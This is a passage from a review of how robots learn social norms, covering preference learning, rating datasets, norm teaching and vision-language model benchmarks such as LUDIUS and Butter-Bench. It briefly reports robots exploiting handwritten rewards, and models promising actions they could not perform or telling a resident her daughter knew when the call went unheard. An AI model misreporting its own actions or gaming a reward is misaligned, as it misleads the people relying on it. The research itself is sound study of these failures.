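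Learning a norm from recorded behaviour could take many deliveries. If couriers stay outside in all 30 recorded lectures, the true rate of entering could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Stalled lectures are rare, so recording enough of them in a single building might take years.

Hospital porters and post-room staff already make these decisions at work. They could wear sensors like those of Nguyen and colleagues and press a button when they decide to wait or come back later. Remote operators are another source. Snackbot's hidden operator, for example, put off deliveries to people in meetings, the kind of choice that SCAND lacks. Recording what happens inside the rooms would raise the same privacy problems as letting in a robot with a camera. Using a timetable and recording only sound levels, not speech, might be enough for most lectures, though not for telling a stalled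 lecture from a quiet one.

Interviews can supply information missing from a movement log. In *Advancing Socially-Aware Navigation for Public Spaces*, Salek Shahrezaie, Manalo and colleagues found no ready reference for the norms of particular public places, so they interviewed 26 people about museums and analysed the first 13 transcripts. One participant described not standing in front of the art as "kind of like etiquette". A movement log would show this norm only as visitors walking around an empty patch of floor. After the interviews, designers would know to include "someone is looking at this picture" as a feature, and could then use the log to measure how far people will walk to avoid getting in the way.

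## Learning norms from people's judgements and reactions

Considerate drivers stay out of lectures, so driving logs contain little information about them. But most people who have sat in a lecture hall know what they would think of a robot coming in. They can judge this from a video, a drawing or a written description, so a robot can learn from their answers without disturbing a class.

### Choosing the better of two runs

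People usually find it easier to say which of two robot runs they prefer than to give each one a score. A program can use these choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour by how much people are likely to approve of it. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. If runs A and B have the scores R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

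P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If two options have equal scores, people should choose each 50% of the time. If A leads by 1 point, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3, about 95%. The program adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Suppose a reward model scores a run on only two things: the time until the handover, with a penalty d for every ten minutes, and whether the robot entered during a lecture, with a penalty e. It starts with d = 0.5 and e = 0. In run A, the robot waits outside hall 2 and hands over the adapter after 30 minutes, for a score of −1.5. In run B, the robot enters during the lecture and hands over the adapter after 4 minutes, for a score of −0.2. The model therefore gives A a 21% chance of being preferred. A student who watches both runs prefers A.

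Each penalty now changes by

(step size) × (1 − P) × (amount in the rejected run − amount in the chosen run)

With a step size of 0.1, e rises by 0.1 × 0.79 × 1, or about 0.08. The rejected run was 26 minutes faster, so d falls by 0.1 × 0.79 × 2.6, or about 0.20. With the new penalties, the model gives A a 33% chance.

The update improved the prediction, but mostly by lowering d, the penalty for delay. That change may be wrong, because the student may care about delays but dislike interruptions more. One comparison can't separate the two explanations. If the student then sees the same two runs with no lecture on and picks the quick one, d goes up again and e, the penalty for interrupting, stays the same. The reward model needs pairs with and without lectures for much the same reason that a log of errands has to include both cases.

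In *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Wang, Wang and Min (2022) applied the method to robots moving among pedestrians. They objected to the handwritten rewards in earlier work, which gave a robot 1 point for reaching its goal and deducted 0.25 for a collision and a little for coming within 0.2 metres of someone. Robots can earn such rewards in ways people dislike, for example by constantly turning around to avoid collisions.

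Their system, FAPL, starts by collecting behaviour for people to compare. The researchers steered a simulated robot through 500 runs with a keyboard, and the robot also explored by itself, rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. Ten students and professionals in robotics then made 1,500 comparisons between clips of about 15 seconds, and could call two clips equally good. The program picked the pairs whose outcomes it predicted with the least certainty. The robot then learned by trial and error to get high scores from the fitted reward model.

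In a simulated crowd of 15 people, the robot trained with FAPL spent 4.8% of its time within 0.3 metres of somebody. The best of the three robots trained with a handwritten reward spent 25.1% of its time that close and took longer to arrive. A robot trained with the same number of comparisons, but without FAPL's keyboard runs and exploration, spent 6.1% of its time that close, so most of the gain probably came from the comparisons.

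Ten people then walked around an open space with a real robot, without knowing which of three policies was steering it. Participants who spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot rated FAPL as more comfortable and natural than the alternatives. One liked that it turned early "to give me enough space". Participants who stayed further away gave all three policies middling scores for comfort, which Wang and colleagues put down to a lack of direct experience. The study was small and didn't test situations such as waiting at a door.

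A rater can judge a robot's swerve from a 15-second clip, but not a whole errand. To judge a wait outside hall 2, for example, the rater has to know that a lecture is on, what is on the tray, and how long the robot will wait.

### Labels without raters

The comparisons for FAPL required at least 12.5 hours of viewing, if the raters watched every clip once. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, replaced the raters with a program. It compares two clips of simulated robot behaviour by fixed criteria and produces a label, which gives each clip's share of the preference:

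1. If only one clip contains a collision, the other clip gets 0.9 and the colliding one 0.1.
2. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets further towards its goal gets about 0.7 and the other about 0.3.
3. The time that the robot spends too close to people shifts the second kind of label by less than 0.1.

A reward model then learns from 2,000 labelled pairs, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that gives some moments more weight than others.

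These labels reflect the preferences of the researchers who ranked the criteria. Few people would dispute putting safety first, but the researchers also ranked progress above personal space. Suppose one clip shows a robot waiting for someone to come through a door, and another shows a robot squeezing past them without touching. The second robot gets further, so its label stays above 0.6 however uncomfortable the person was. By the same rule, a robot that waits outside a lecture is ranked below one that drives up to the lectern without hitting anybody.

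Chen and colleagues compared their reward model, which was fitted to automatic labels, with one fitted to human labels. They trained robots with each model, using three learning algorithms, and counted how often the robots reached their goals without colliding. The success rates were 94.6%, 95.4% and 90.6% with the automatic labels, against 93.2%, 82.6% and 62.2% with the human ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the subjectivity of human raters. But the test measured collisions and arrivals, the two outcomes that count most in the automatic labels, and nobody asked people how they liked the resulting behaviour. Automatic labels make it easy to teach a robot not to hit people, but they can't teach it a norm that the labels' designers left out.

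### Scores and reasons

Raters can also score actions one at a time, which makes it easy to ask about actions other than driving. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020), in *Mind Your Manners!*, generated pictures of a living room with a Pepper robot and varying numbers of people, children and animals. Their dataset, MANNERS-DB, contains 15 opinions on each scene from online raters, who scored actions such as vacuuming, carrying drinks or starting a conversation from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). Raters disapproved of vacuuming close to people, but found a conversation more appropriate if the robot was near a person and facing them. A neural network given facts about each scene, such as distances and whether music was playing, predicted the ratings with a typical error of about half a point.

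*Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of the same kind for scenes in offices, a hallway and a meeting room. Its network took the pictures directly as input and learned one room after another, retraining on a few old examples so that it didn't forget earlier rooms. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each picture had only about three ratings, so the averages were noisy, which limited how closely any network could match them.

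These scores cover actions missing from movement logs, since a rater can disapprove of starting a conversation in a meeting even if no robot has tried it. But a still picture doesn't show whether the meeting is about to end. Each score also rates only one action, so a robot can learn that speaking to Dr Lind now scores 1.5 without learning whether waiting 26 minutes would score any better.

A score also doesn't show why the rater gave it. The raters in MANNERS-DB had to explain their answers in a sentence or so, and *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) used such explanations from an enlarged set of living-room scenes. One language model first scored each action from a written description of the scene. Another sorted people's explanations into categories, such as whether people were busy, whether the robot was too close and whether the action was safe. A neural network then combined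 the scores with these categories to predict the person's ratings.

Explanations reduced the typical error from 1.21 to 1.09 points and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.57 when networks started from GPT-4o's scores. Both networks in this comparison learned to correct those scores, so the gain comes from the explanations. However, each explanation came from the person whose ratings the network was predicting. A robot would have to get the explanation before it could predict the rating, and it could have asked for the rating instead. Explanations are probably more useful for the next errand. If Dr Lind says "not now, I'm in the middle of a proof", the robot can tell that the objection might not apply during a break.

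Doğan and colleagues wanted the robot to ask for reasons only in scenes where people were likely to disagree. A program that tried to spot these scenes did hardly better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of at most 56% on the enlarged dataset. Eleven people who guessed whether others would agree about a scene did no better, scoring 45%. A designer's confidence that everyone would find a behaviour acceptable is therefore weak evidence that they would.

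### Asking and teaching

A robot that doesn't know a room's norms can ask about them. Ayub and Wagner let their Pepper robot ask up to three yes/no questions at each of ten locations, two for each of five room types. It asked whether it was allowed to do things such as talk quietly, listen or walk around, and three questions took about ten seconds. For each room type and action, Pepper stored an interval between 0 and 1 for how certain it was that it had permission. A single yes gave [1, 1] and a single no gave [0, 0]. Pepper was told it couldn't talk quietly in the first library but could in the second, so the interval widened from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5].

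That interval could mean that people disagree about libraries in general, or that the two libraries have different norms. A robot could start to distinguish these explanations if it stored answers for each room as well as each room type. Pepper also chose its questions at random, so it never asked some useful ones, such as whether it might use its camera in an office. An experimenter typed in answers based on earlier studies of norms. Ayub and Wagner left it to future work to have the robot act on those answers. The demonstration shows how to store answers, but it didn't test what people in a real library would say or whether they would tire of being asked.

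The wording of a question also matters, because "Do you mind?" asks for a personal preference, while "What is one supposed to do here?" asks for a norm. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) begin with the second kind of question in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, where they had 80 people list the norms for pictures of everyday scenes.

Another 100 people then saw a picture and several actions, and decided whether each action was prescribed or forbidden in that scene. They recognised nearly all the prescriptions that belonged to a scene, but were slower and less reliable with prohibitions. This suggests that designers should ask people about "wait outside until the lecture ends" rather than "don't enter during a lecture". A prescription also gives the robot an action to take, while a prohibition only rules one out.

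People's answers go into a starting list of norms. Each entry links a context, an action and a number from −1 (the strongest prohibition) to 1 (the strongest prescription). Malle and colleagues also treat efficiency as a norm, with a strength of perhaps 0.3, so that the robot can weigh speed and manners on the same scale.

People from the community where the robot will work then play a game with it. They give it a task, it proposes a plan, and they correct the plan before any robot moves. Suppose a member of staff asks it to take the adapter to Dr Lind, and it proposes to drive straight to the lectern. The correction depends on what went wrong:

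- If the robot has mistaken the context, the teacher can say, "The lecture is still on."
- If a norm is missing, they can add one: "During lectures, wait outside."
- If the robot knows the norm but gives it too little weight, they can say, "Waiting matters more than being quick."

A preference between two runs contains none of this detail. The game also lets the robot propose bad plans safely. This helps it learn prohibitions, which a well-behaved community rarely breaks where a robot could see. If teachers contradict each other, the program can point this out and ask them to clarify. Malle and colleagues want to move the game from text to virtual reality and finally to a physical robot. They say they have not yet fully tested the method.

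### From a sentence to a setting

Users of a robot at work may tell it to keep its distance. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, turned such remarks into weights for the policy that controls the robot's movement. A vision-language model describes the robot's surroundings, including the type of room, the lighting and whether anyone is there. A language model then rewrites the remark as a rule for that context and adds it to a list that people can read and edit. Another step converts the rules that currently apply into four weights between 0 and 1, for taking a short route, keeping away from people, keeping away from objects, and speed. The policy has learned to drive with different weights, so it needs no retraining when they change.

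In one study, 24 people looked at pictures of rooms and described how they would want a robot to move there. They found the resulting rules easy to interpret, with average ratings of 6.35 and 6.08 out of 7 for two language models. No robot was tested following these participants' wishes. In a separate test in an office, a request for more distance increased a robot's average distance from a person from 1.01 to 1.25 metres, and a request to slow down reduced its speed from 0.23 to 0.09 metres per second.

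Some changes had side effects. In a home kitchen, a preference for efficiency shortened the robot's path from 3.26 to 2.96 metres but cut its average speed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those averages, the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14.

The system takes roughly 19 seconds to describe the scene, update the rules and set the weights. The robot keeps driving meanwhile, but a person who asks for more room in a corridor will have walked past before anything changes. The four weights also cover only how the robot moves, so it could store the rule "stay out of lectures", but none of the weights would keep it out of hall 2.

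Another weakness is that the program deletes a stored rule when a new preference contradicts it, which causes problems when several people share a robot. If Ms Okoro asked the robot to keep away from her desk, and a requester in a hurry later told it to take the direct route past her, the program would keep only the second request. Sethuraman and colleagues suggest consulting the user about conflicts, but the robot would have to consult Ms Okoro as well. Storing who asked for each rule and whom it protects would be a first step.

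### Corrections, reactions and silence

A correction can also serve as a reward signal. *Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks* (Hayes and Marge, 2020) proposes a system for people who explore a building through a remote robot. The robot gets a negative reward when a user corrects or repeats an instruction, and a positive one when the user accepts what it did.

Corrections are hard to distinguish from new instructions. If a user says "Go to the room in front of you" and then "Turn to face the desk", the second instruction may correct the first or be the next step. Hayes and Marge therefore planned to begin with unambiguous answers of the form "No, do this" or "Yes, do that next". They reported no results.

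Bystanders often give a robot no instructions, so it would have to learn from what they do. They may step back, frown, stop talking or shut a door, but each of these reactions is ambiguous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot annoys 10% of the people it passes, and that 40% of annoyed people frown, compared with 10% of everyone else. A frown would then mean annoyance only about 31% of the time, so a robot that treated every frown as a punishment would learn mostly from frowns it didn't cause.

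Average reactions would be more informative than single ones. If people in one corridor frown twice as often when the robot passes as when a colleague does, the robot is probably part of the cause. Shut doors might be even better evidence, since people working alongside the remote-controlled robots began shutting theirs because of the noise. But frequent frowns don't show what the robot did wrong. To find out, the robot could vary one thing at a time, such as its volume, and check whether the reactions change, although this means annoying some people on purpose.

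The absence of a reaction is even harder to interpret. Suppose a robot drives into hall 2 and annoys all 200 students. If each has a 0.5% chance of complaining, there is a 37% chance that nobody complains, and a program that counted silence as approval would wrongly conclude that nobody minded. People may also keep quiet because they are being polite, don't know whom to tell, or think the lecturer ordered the robot. Silence should therefore barely change the reward model, unless the robot has given people an easy way to object.

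### Whose answers go into the average

Even clear answers can mislead if they come from people the robot didn't affect. The raters for FAPL watched clips of a simulated crowd rather than walking in one. Someone who watches a video of a robot entering a lecture can still judge that it broke a norm, but will probably be worse at judging how much that mattered than someone in the room who lost their place in a proof.

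Requesters have the opposite problem, because they are involved but gain from speed. Suppose a building collects 120 comparisons between a robot waiting outside a lecture and driving in. Requesters supply 100 comparisons and prefer driving in 80 times. Students supply the other 20 and always prefer waiting. Driving in wins 80 to 40, so a Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the robot interrupts lectures. Because the model already fits the data perfectly, sampling the students properly would help more than a better network.

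The formula also measures how often people prefer something, not how much. If 60% of people slightly prefer a quick delivery and 40% would lose their train of thought, the quick delivery still gets the higher score. Averaging ratings can similarly hide a minority's strong objections. If everyone gives waiting a 3, while driving in gets a 5 from 60% of people and a 1 from the other 40%, driving in has the higher average, 3.4, even though those 40% consider it very inappropriate.

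Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept every person's answers separate in *InterSocialBench*. They wrote 210 situations for a companion robot at home and asked 100 people to respond to 40 each. For every situation, participants marked which of the robot's options were appropriate and which inappropriate, and chose the one they would want most. On average, the most popular first choice in a situation got only 51.5% of the votes.

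People agreed more about what was acceptable than about what they liked best. When the robot's battery was low and it had a task in about 25 minutes, 11 of 16 participants most wanted it to go and charge. Only one most wanted it to keep somebody company quietly, but 12 of 17 marked that as appropriate. For an errand robot, avoiding what people reject is probably a better aim than guessing what they like best.

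Some of the disagreement came from individuals changing their own answers. Xu and colleagues showed each participant one situation twice, and 56 of the 99 with usable answers changed their first choice. We can't tell from a single repeated question whether they were inattentive or didn't mind which option the robot took. Either way, a robot shouldn't treat one answer as a person's settled view. These results all come from written scenes set in a home, and people might agree more about lectures, where the norm is better known.

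Language models can supply more answers, but replacing people with the models Xu and colleagues tested would make a community look more united than it is. Seven models, each playing 16 different personalities, responded to the same situations as people. With equal numbers of responses, people gave an average of 4.68 different first choices per situation, and the models gave between 2.06 and 3.46.

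Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, instead used the methods of recommender systems, which predict how much a customer will like a film from the ratings of many other customers. They took 9,238 sets of ratings by 444 people, about 21 from each, for the enlarged collection of living-room scenes. In simplified form, the predicted score is

(what most people think of this action in this scene) + (how this person's tastes differ) + (how generous this person's ratings are)

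The middle term lets the program learn, for instance, that a particular person objects to hot food near children. The last term lets it distinguish a strict rater from someone who dislikes robots. Ozbey and colleagues found that adding such personal terms helped several kinds of network predict individual people's ratings more accurately, even when each person had rated only a few scenes.

A personal profile would be useful at Ms Okoro's desk, where one person's wishes matter most. In hall 2, a robot can't wait outside for some students and drive in for others, but it could use their separate scores to find the plan that the fewest people consider inappropriate.

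## What vision-language models know about norms and what they do

People have to provide recordings, ratings and corrections, and a robot in a new building starts with none. A vision-language model has some general knowledge of manners from its training. If asked whether a courier should interrupt a lecturer mid-sentence to hand over an adapter, it will almost certainly advise against it.

A model that gives that answer could still send a robot into hall 2. Knowing a norm here means only that the model answers correctly when asked. The model also has to recognize that the norm applies when nobody has mentioned manners, by picking out a timetable entry or a voice behind the door from the rest of its input. Then it has to act on the norm by producing a plan that keeps the robot outside until 10:50 and still gets the adapter to Dr Lind.

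### Naming the rule

Zhao and colleagues designed their simulated scenes, 50 of each of eleven kinds, to show where a model goes wrong. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned for every scene with three versions of the instruction, which gave the goal alone, the goal with a broad hint (such as a request to follow traffic rules), or the goal with the rule itself (such as a reminder to use the crossing). The pictures, permitted actions and scoring were the same for all three versions.

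When given the goal alone, the models usually reached it but followed the norm in only 24.7% of trials. They followed the norm in 43.9% of trials when given the broad hint and in 63.8% when given the rule itself. Joint success, the share of trials in which they both reached the goal and followed the norm, rose from 20.3% with the goal alone to 34.5% with the hint and 50.6% with the rule.

| Kind of scene | Compliance, goal alone | Compliance, broad hint | Compliance, rule named | Joint success, rule named |
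|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking to someone who is in the way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 42.7% |
| Joining the end of a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Staying out of a private room | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% | 47.3% |
| Putting a shared mop back | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| All eleven kinds | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% | 50.6% |

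In the private-room scenes, a friend asks the robot to help find his ball, which is in somebody's bedroom with the door open. The norm is not to enter someone else's bedroom without permission, and the robot can follow it and still help by telling him where the ball is. When the instruction gave only the goal, the models followed the norm in one of 150 trials. When it also stated the norm, they followed it in 107. Some people would say that a friend who wants his ball back has already agreed to the robot going in, and Zhao and colleagues report no human scores. Still, the results show that the models could follow the rule but almost never did unless told to.

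A simpler explanation for the mop scenes may be that a run ends as soon as the model judges the task finished, and mopping the floor completes everything in the instruction. This may also explain why the models never washed a dish after eating from it. An errand robot could similarly leave a door open or fail to return a borrowed trolley.

If a model follows a norm only when it notices that the norm applies, and then follows it as often as it does when the instruction names the rule, the models would have noticed the norm in 24.7/63.8, or about 39%, of trials. The figure is 74% for conversations and 1% for private rooms. This estimate is rough because a model can leave a conversation alone by luck, and because naming a rule may also make it seem more important. It also doesn't explain why the models broke the rule in 36% of trials when it was in their instructions.

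Naming the rule can even reduce joint success. In the conversation scenes, the robot is lost and should ask the one person who is free. When the models were told not to interrupt people who are talking, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but joint success fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials with the rule stated, they followed the norm without completing the task, perhaps because they spoke to nobody. Similarly, a robot told not to disturb lectures might return to its charger without delivering the adapter.

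For all the scenes combined, the mix of failures, which a separate model sorted by cause, changed in the same direction. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials when models were given only the goal to 12.5% when they were also given the rule, while failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 97 of 120 of the sorting model's labels, but could see them while judging.

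The scores also depend on details of how success is counted. In the scenes where someone is in the way, the robot is supposed to fetch a toy bear, but speaking to the person counts as both reaching the goal and following the norm. The 97% joint success rate therefore shows that the models spoke first, but it is little evidence of whether they fetched the bear.

### Relevant facts or general norms

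Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help. Given only the goal, it followed the norm in 21.6% of trials. Compliance rose only to 24.5% when a search program added five norms from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 entries about what people consider expected, normal or taboo in various settings. It rose to 67.1% when Gemini instead received a short human-written description of the relevant facts, such as that some people were talking and somebody nearby appeared to be free. That was almost as high as the 70.4% it reached when given the rule itself.

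Gemini could evidently infer many of the norms once it had the right facts. This suggests that it failed mainly by missing those facts, and that a better description of the scene would help more than a longer list of norms. For the adapter errand, "Dr Lind is lecturing in hall 2 until 10:50" would probably help the model more than a handbook of university etiquette.

The comparison is biased towards the descriptions, though, because the people who wrote them knew which norm each scene was meant to test and had already noticed the relevant details. Some descriptions also went beyond facts. The one for private rooms included the prompt "consider whether you should enter". The search program had to find suitable norms from the instruction, the visible objects and the location, and nobody checked whether the five it chose were relevant. A program must notice that a lecture is on before it can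 search for the norm about lectures, and a search based on "adapter" and "corridor" may return advice about cables instead.

A robot's software could generate some of these descriptions automatically by filling in the same template for the model each time: what the destination is being used for, who is inside, whether the door is shut and when the room will be free. Timetables and sensors can supply much of this information. The template would still leave out a freshly mopped corridor unless its designers had thought of wet floors.

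Zhao and colleagues tried to automate the descriptions by training a small vision-language model on 1,100 artificial pictures. For each scene, the model generated a sentence or two about the relevant facts and the norm. It named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. With these descriptions, Gemini's compliance rose to 50.2% and its joint success rose from 19.5% to 46.0%. When the small model was given only the goal and not the picture, joint success was 15.8%, so the descriptions depended on the scene.

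Naming the right norm didn't guarantee the right action. For private rooms, the small model named the norm correctly in 94% of scenes, yet Gemini achieved joint success in only 16%. For conversations, the small model was correct in 50% of scenes and Gemini achieved joint success in 74%, presumably because Gemini often chose the free person without help.

### Seeing where people are going

Before a model can notice that a robot is about to get in someone's way, it has to understand what the people around the robot are doing. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 crowded 2.5-second scenes from SCAND, the recordings of people steering robots around a Texas campus. For each scene, at least five people answered multiple-choice questions about where pedestrians were, how they moved, and whether and how they were interacting with the robot. Models then answered the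 same 4,968 questions from the same pictures, which included a view from above with every pedestrian numbered.

The main score is the probability of agreement:

PA = average over all questions of (people who gave the same answer) / (people who answered)

Each answer's score is the share of people who gave it, so if four of five people say that a pedestrian is yielding to the robot, "yes" scores 0.8 and "no" scores 0.2. Because people disagree, the highest possible score was 0.74, from always giving the most popular answer. An average person scored 0.60. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 0.62, slightly below the 0.64 of a simple program that applied handwritten rules to the pedestrians' positions.

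Models did relatively well on the social questions, where o4-mini scored 0.66 and the most popular answers scored 0.76. On questions about positions in a single picture, such as who is on the left, the best model scored 0.56 and the most popular answers scored 0.71. The models may have done better on the social questions partly because they could see their own earlier answers. Without those answers, GPT-4o's social score fell from 0.47 to 0.35.

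These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be much better at judging positions. The handwritten rules still suggest a sensible division of labour, in which the robot measures where people are with a laser scanner and gives those positions to the language model. Munje and colleagues found that extra information about the scene also brought the models' choice of where to drive next closer to that of the human operators.

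### A house that supplies its rules

Newer models do much better on *LUDIUS*, the benchmark about a household robot. It contains 750 scored episodes spread over six simulated weeks. The robot can speak, knock, search rooms, carry things and look up what residents told it earlier in the week. A language model plays the residents. The robot passes an episode only if it meets every required condition.

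GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5% of the episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 82.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 80.3%. GPT-4o, an older model with the same tools, passed 24.3%. In the edition about the family's New Year customs, the best models passed 87% and GPT-4o passed 37%. The benchmark supplies those customs as rules, so this edition mainly tests whether a model can find the relevant rule and carry it out.

The test with reversed customs supports this reading. Models passed 56 of 57 cases, and the one failure came from a model that used up its permitted calls by repeatedly searching its memory. GPT-5.6 Sol handed an object to an elder with both hands when the family's rule required it, and with only one when the rule was reversed. The test included only cases that a model had already passed with the original custom, so it doesn't show how often models follow unusual rules overall.

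*LUDIUS* separately scores whether the robot attempted a suitable response, even if it didn't succeed. In the week with an older married couple, GPT-4o attempted one in 61.3% of episodes but passed only 27.3%, while GPT-6 Astra attempted one in 93.3% and passed 92.0%. Much of GPT-4o's gap arose because it often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents heard nothing. Clearer tools and better handling of failed commands raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average pass rate in three of the weeks from 46.2% to 67.0%. A low score can therefore reflect the software around a model as well as the model's judgement.

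Even the best models sometimes fail to do what they have just said. In one episode, Emma wants something filling before an exam, and a family rule forbids seaweed soup on exam days. GPT-6 Astra avoided the soup and told her, "Rice cakes it is", but never went to get the rice cakes. In another, a woman in a wheelchair feels dizzy, and the robot should bring her something sweet and fetch her daughter from the bedroom. Claude Fable 5.2 brought an apple, called the daughter from somewhere she couldn't hear it, and then told the woman that her daughter knew. A robot that passes on messages in an office could easily make the same mistake.

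Models can also make promises that the robot has no means of keeping. When a resident asked the robot to make sure she stopped at 10:20, six leading models all promised to come and tell her, although the robot had no alarm or timer. An errand robot that promises to return to hall 2 at 10:50 likewise needs a timer or some other trigger to start it moving at 10:46.

Models did worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to step in. In about 40% of the leading models' failures of this kind, the robot offered help or joined a conversation at the wrong time. For example, most of these models brought a resident her cup while she was reading. Models also did badly when several people wanted different things. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate in the edition about groups, 77%, and no other model got above 71%. Errands often involve such conflicts, since the requester wants speed and the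 bystanders want quiet.

### Why the two benchmarks can both be right

Taken alone, Zhao and colleagues' results might suggest that models ignore unstated norms, while the New Year scores suggest that models follow household customs nearly nine times out of ten. The results are compatible because the tests differ in several ways.

| | Zhao and colleagues | *LUDIUS*, New Year edition |
|---|---|---|
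| Where the norm comes from | The model has to infer it from a picture, unless a hint supplies it | Household rules and residents' earlier remarks |
| General instruction | Complete the task | Help in the way a considerate member of the household would |
| Strongest models | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Astra |
| Support for the model | A list of actions and at most three rounds of planning | Memory search, speech from residents, and usually 30 to 90 commands |
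| What counts | Separate scores for the goal and the norm | One pass for meeting all the conditions |

The 24.7% and the 87% therefore measure different things. To pass in the New Year edition, the robot must do what the residents need as well as follow the rule, so a pass is closer to joint success than to compliance. Zhao and colleagues' models achieved 50.6% joint success when the instruction named the rule, which is a fairer comparison with the 87%. The remaining gap could come from newer models, better tools or easier scenes. GPT-4o scored 37% with the same tools, so the models probably account for much of the gap.

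The New Year edition always gives models the rules, so it has no equivalent of the 20.3% joint success without hints. A high score there shows that current models can act on rules they are given, but doesn't show how often they would notice a norm that nobody had supplied. Testing the newest models on Zhao and colleagues' scenes would help to answer that, as would removing the family's rules and checking which customs the models still follow.

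The general instruction may matter too, because telling a model to behave like a considerate member of the household gives it a broad hint about manners. In Zhao and colleagues' scenes, a broad hint alone raised compliance from 24.7% to 43.9%. Such a hint is worth including in an errand robot's instructions, since it is easy to add. But it didn't help with every norm: in the scenes about washing a dish, compliance stayed at 0% until the instruction mentioned the dishes.

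Neither benchmark tests a lecture hall. Zhao and colleagues made sure the evidence for every norm was visible in the first picture, whereas the evidence for Dr Lind's lecture is behind a closed door. The closest case in *LUDIUS* is probably the resident on a work call, but in that case the robot has a rule against speaking to her, and the call ends within minutes. A robot at hall 2 would have to infer from a timetable or muffled speech that a lecture was under way, work out that 200 people were inside, and remember the adapter for 26 minutes, perhaps while running another errand.

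### An earlier test in a real office

Both benchmarks use simulated robots. In October 2025, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put models in control of a small physical robot at the office of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The robot had wheels and a tray but no arms. It had to find some packages, work out which one contained butter, deliver the butter, and combine these steps into one errand. Each model tried six tasks, five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 40%, while three people who steered the robot through a web page with the same tools averaged 95%. Much stronger models have since replaced all those tested, so the 40% reflects only the models available in autumn 2025.

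Two of the tasks involved expectations that the instruction left out. In one, the person who wanted the butter had left the desk marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and either ask where they were or keep looking. No model did this in any trial. In the other, the instruction was to deliver the butter and go back to charge. The robot was supposed to wait until the person had taken the butter or confirmed that they had it. The models waited in 10% of trials. Grok 4 announced a delivery and left for its charger six seconds later.

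People passed the second task only 67% of the time, because one of the three operators didn't wait. The models also had an instruction to ask questions only if a task required it, because the company was very busy. That instruction was meant to protect people from interruptions, but it may have made the models worse at other manners by discouraging them from asking where someone was or whether that person had the butter.

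The researchers also asked the robot to go to a colleague's desk and describe what was there. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture that included an open laptop with an inbox on its screen. For security reasons, GPT-5 refused to read out or share the text, but it then told the person exactly where to find the laptop. It evidently applied the norm about confidential information only to the text.

### Choosing between paths

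A model can also help the motion planner, by judging paths that ordinary software has already found. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, built such a system for the four-legged robot Spot. It works as follows:

1. A camera and a laser scanner locate people, and a prediction program estimates where they will walk in the next 2.4 seconds.
2. The planner raises the cost of driving where people are likely to be and finds several collision-free paths to the goal. It forces some of them through points off the direct route, because a polite path is often a detour.
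3. It groups similar paths, keeps three to six, and draws them with numbers on the camera picture.
4. A vision-language model describes each path in a sentence, chooses one and gives a reason.
5. The planner keeps producing new paths as the robot moves and follows the one closest to the model's choice. A separate controller sets the speed and avoids collisions.

GPT-4o chose paths well but too slowly. Fang and colleagues therefore had it choose paths in 4,851 pictures from SCAND and trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5 7B, to imitate its answers. The limits in *EvoPlan* came from how SCAND's drivers behaved, but Fang and colleagues used the drivers' routes only to suggest a direction for the goal, so the robot learned manners from GPT-4o's answers.

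The team staged four situations and ran each three times. A person cleaned a glass wall from a ladder, two people talked while walking, one person photographed another, and several people queued at a vending machine. The robot never entered the areas it was supposed to avoid, such as the space between the photographer and the subject. It passed the ladder in 28.5 seconds without entering a 1.8-metre square around it. A navigation policy trained partly on SCAND took 46.2 seconds and spent 12.3 of them inside the square.

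Another system in the comparison, VLM-Social-Nav, asks a model to judge only the robot's next movement. It did nearly as well at the ladder, but when it met the people walking and talking, it stopped and turned on the spot in front of a pedestrian, and didn't reach the goal within 90 seconds. Choosing between whole paths probably helps because the model can see where each one leads.

The model accounts for only part of the result. In ten other scenes, 39.2% of the planner's candidate paths cut through a group when it didn't account for people's future movement, and 8.9% did with the full 2.4-second prediction. The prediction program had therefore removed most of these paths before the candidates reached the model. The staged tests were also small, and people stood or walked where the researchers had told them to. The tests measured time and distance rather than how comfortable people felt.

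### Scores, delays and reasons

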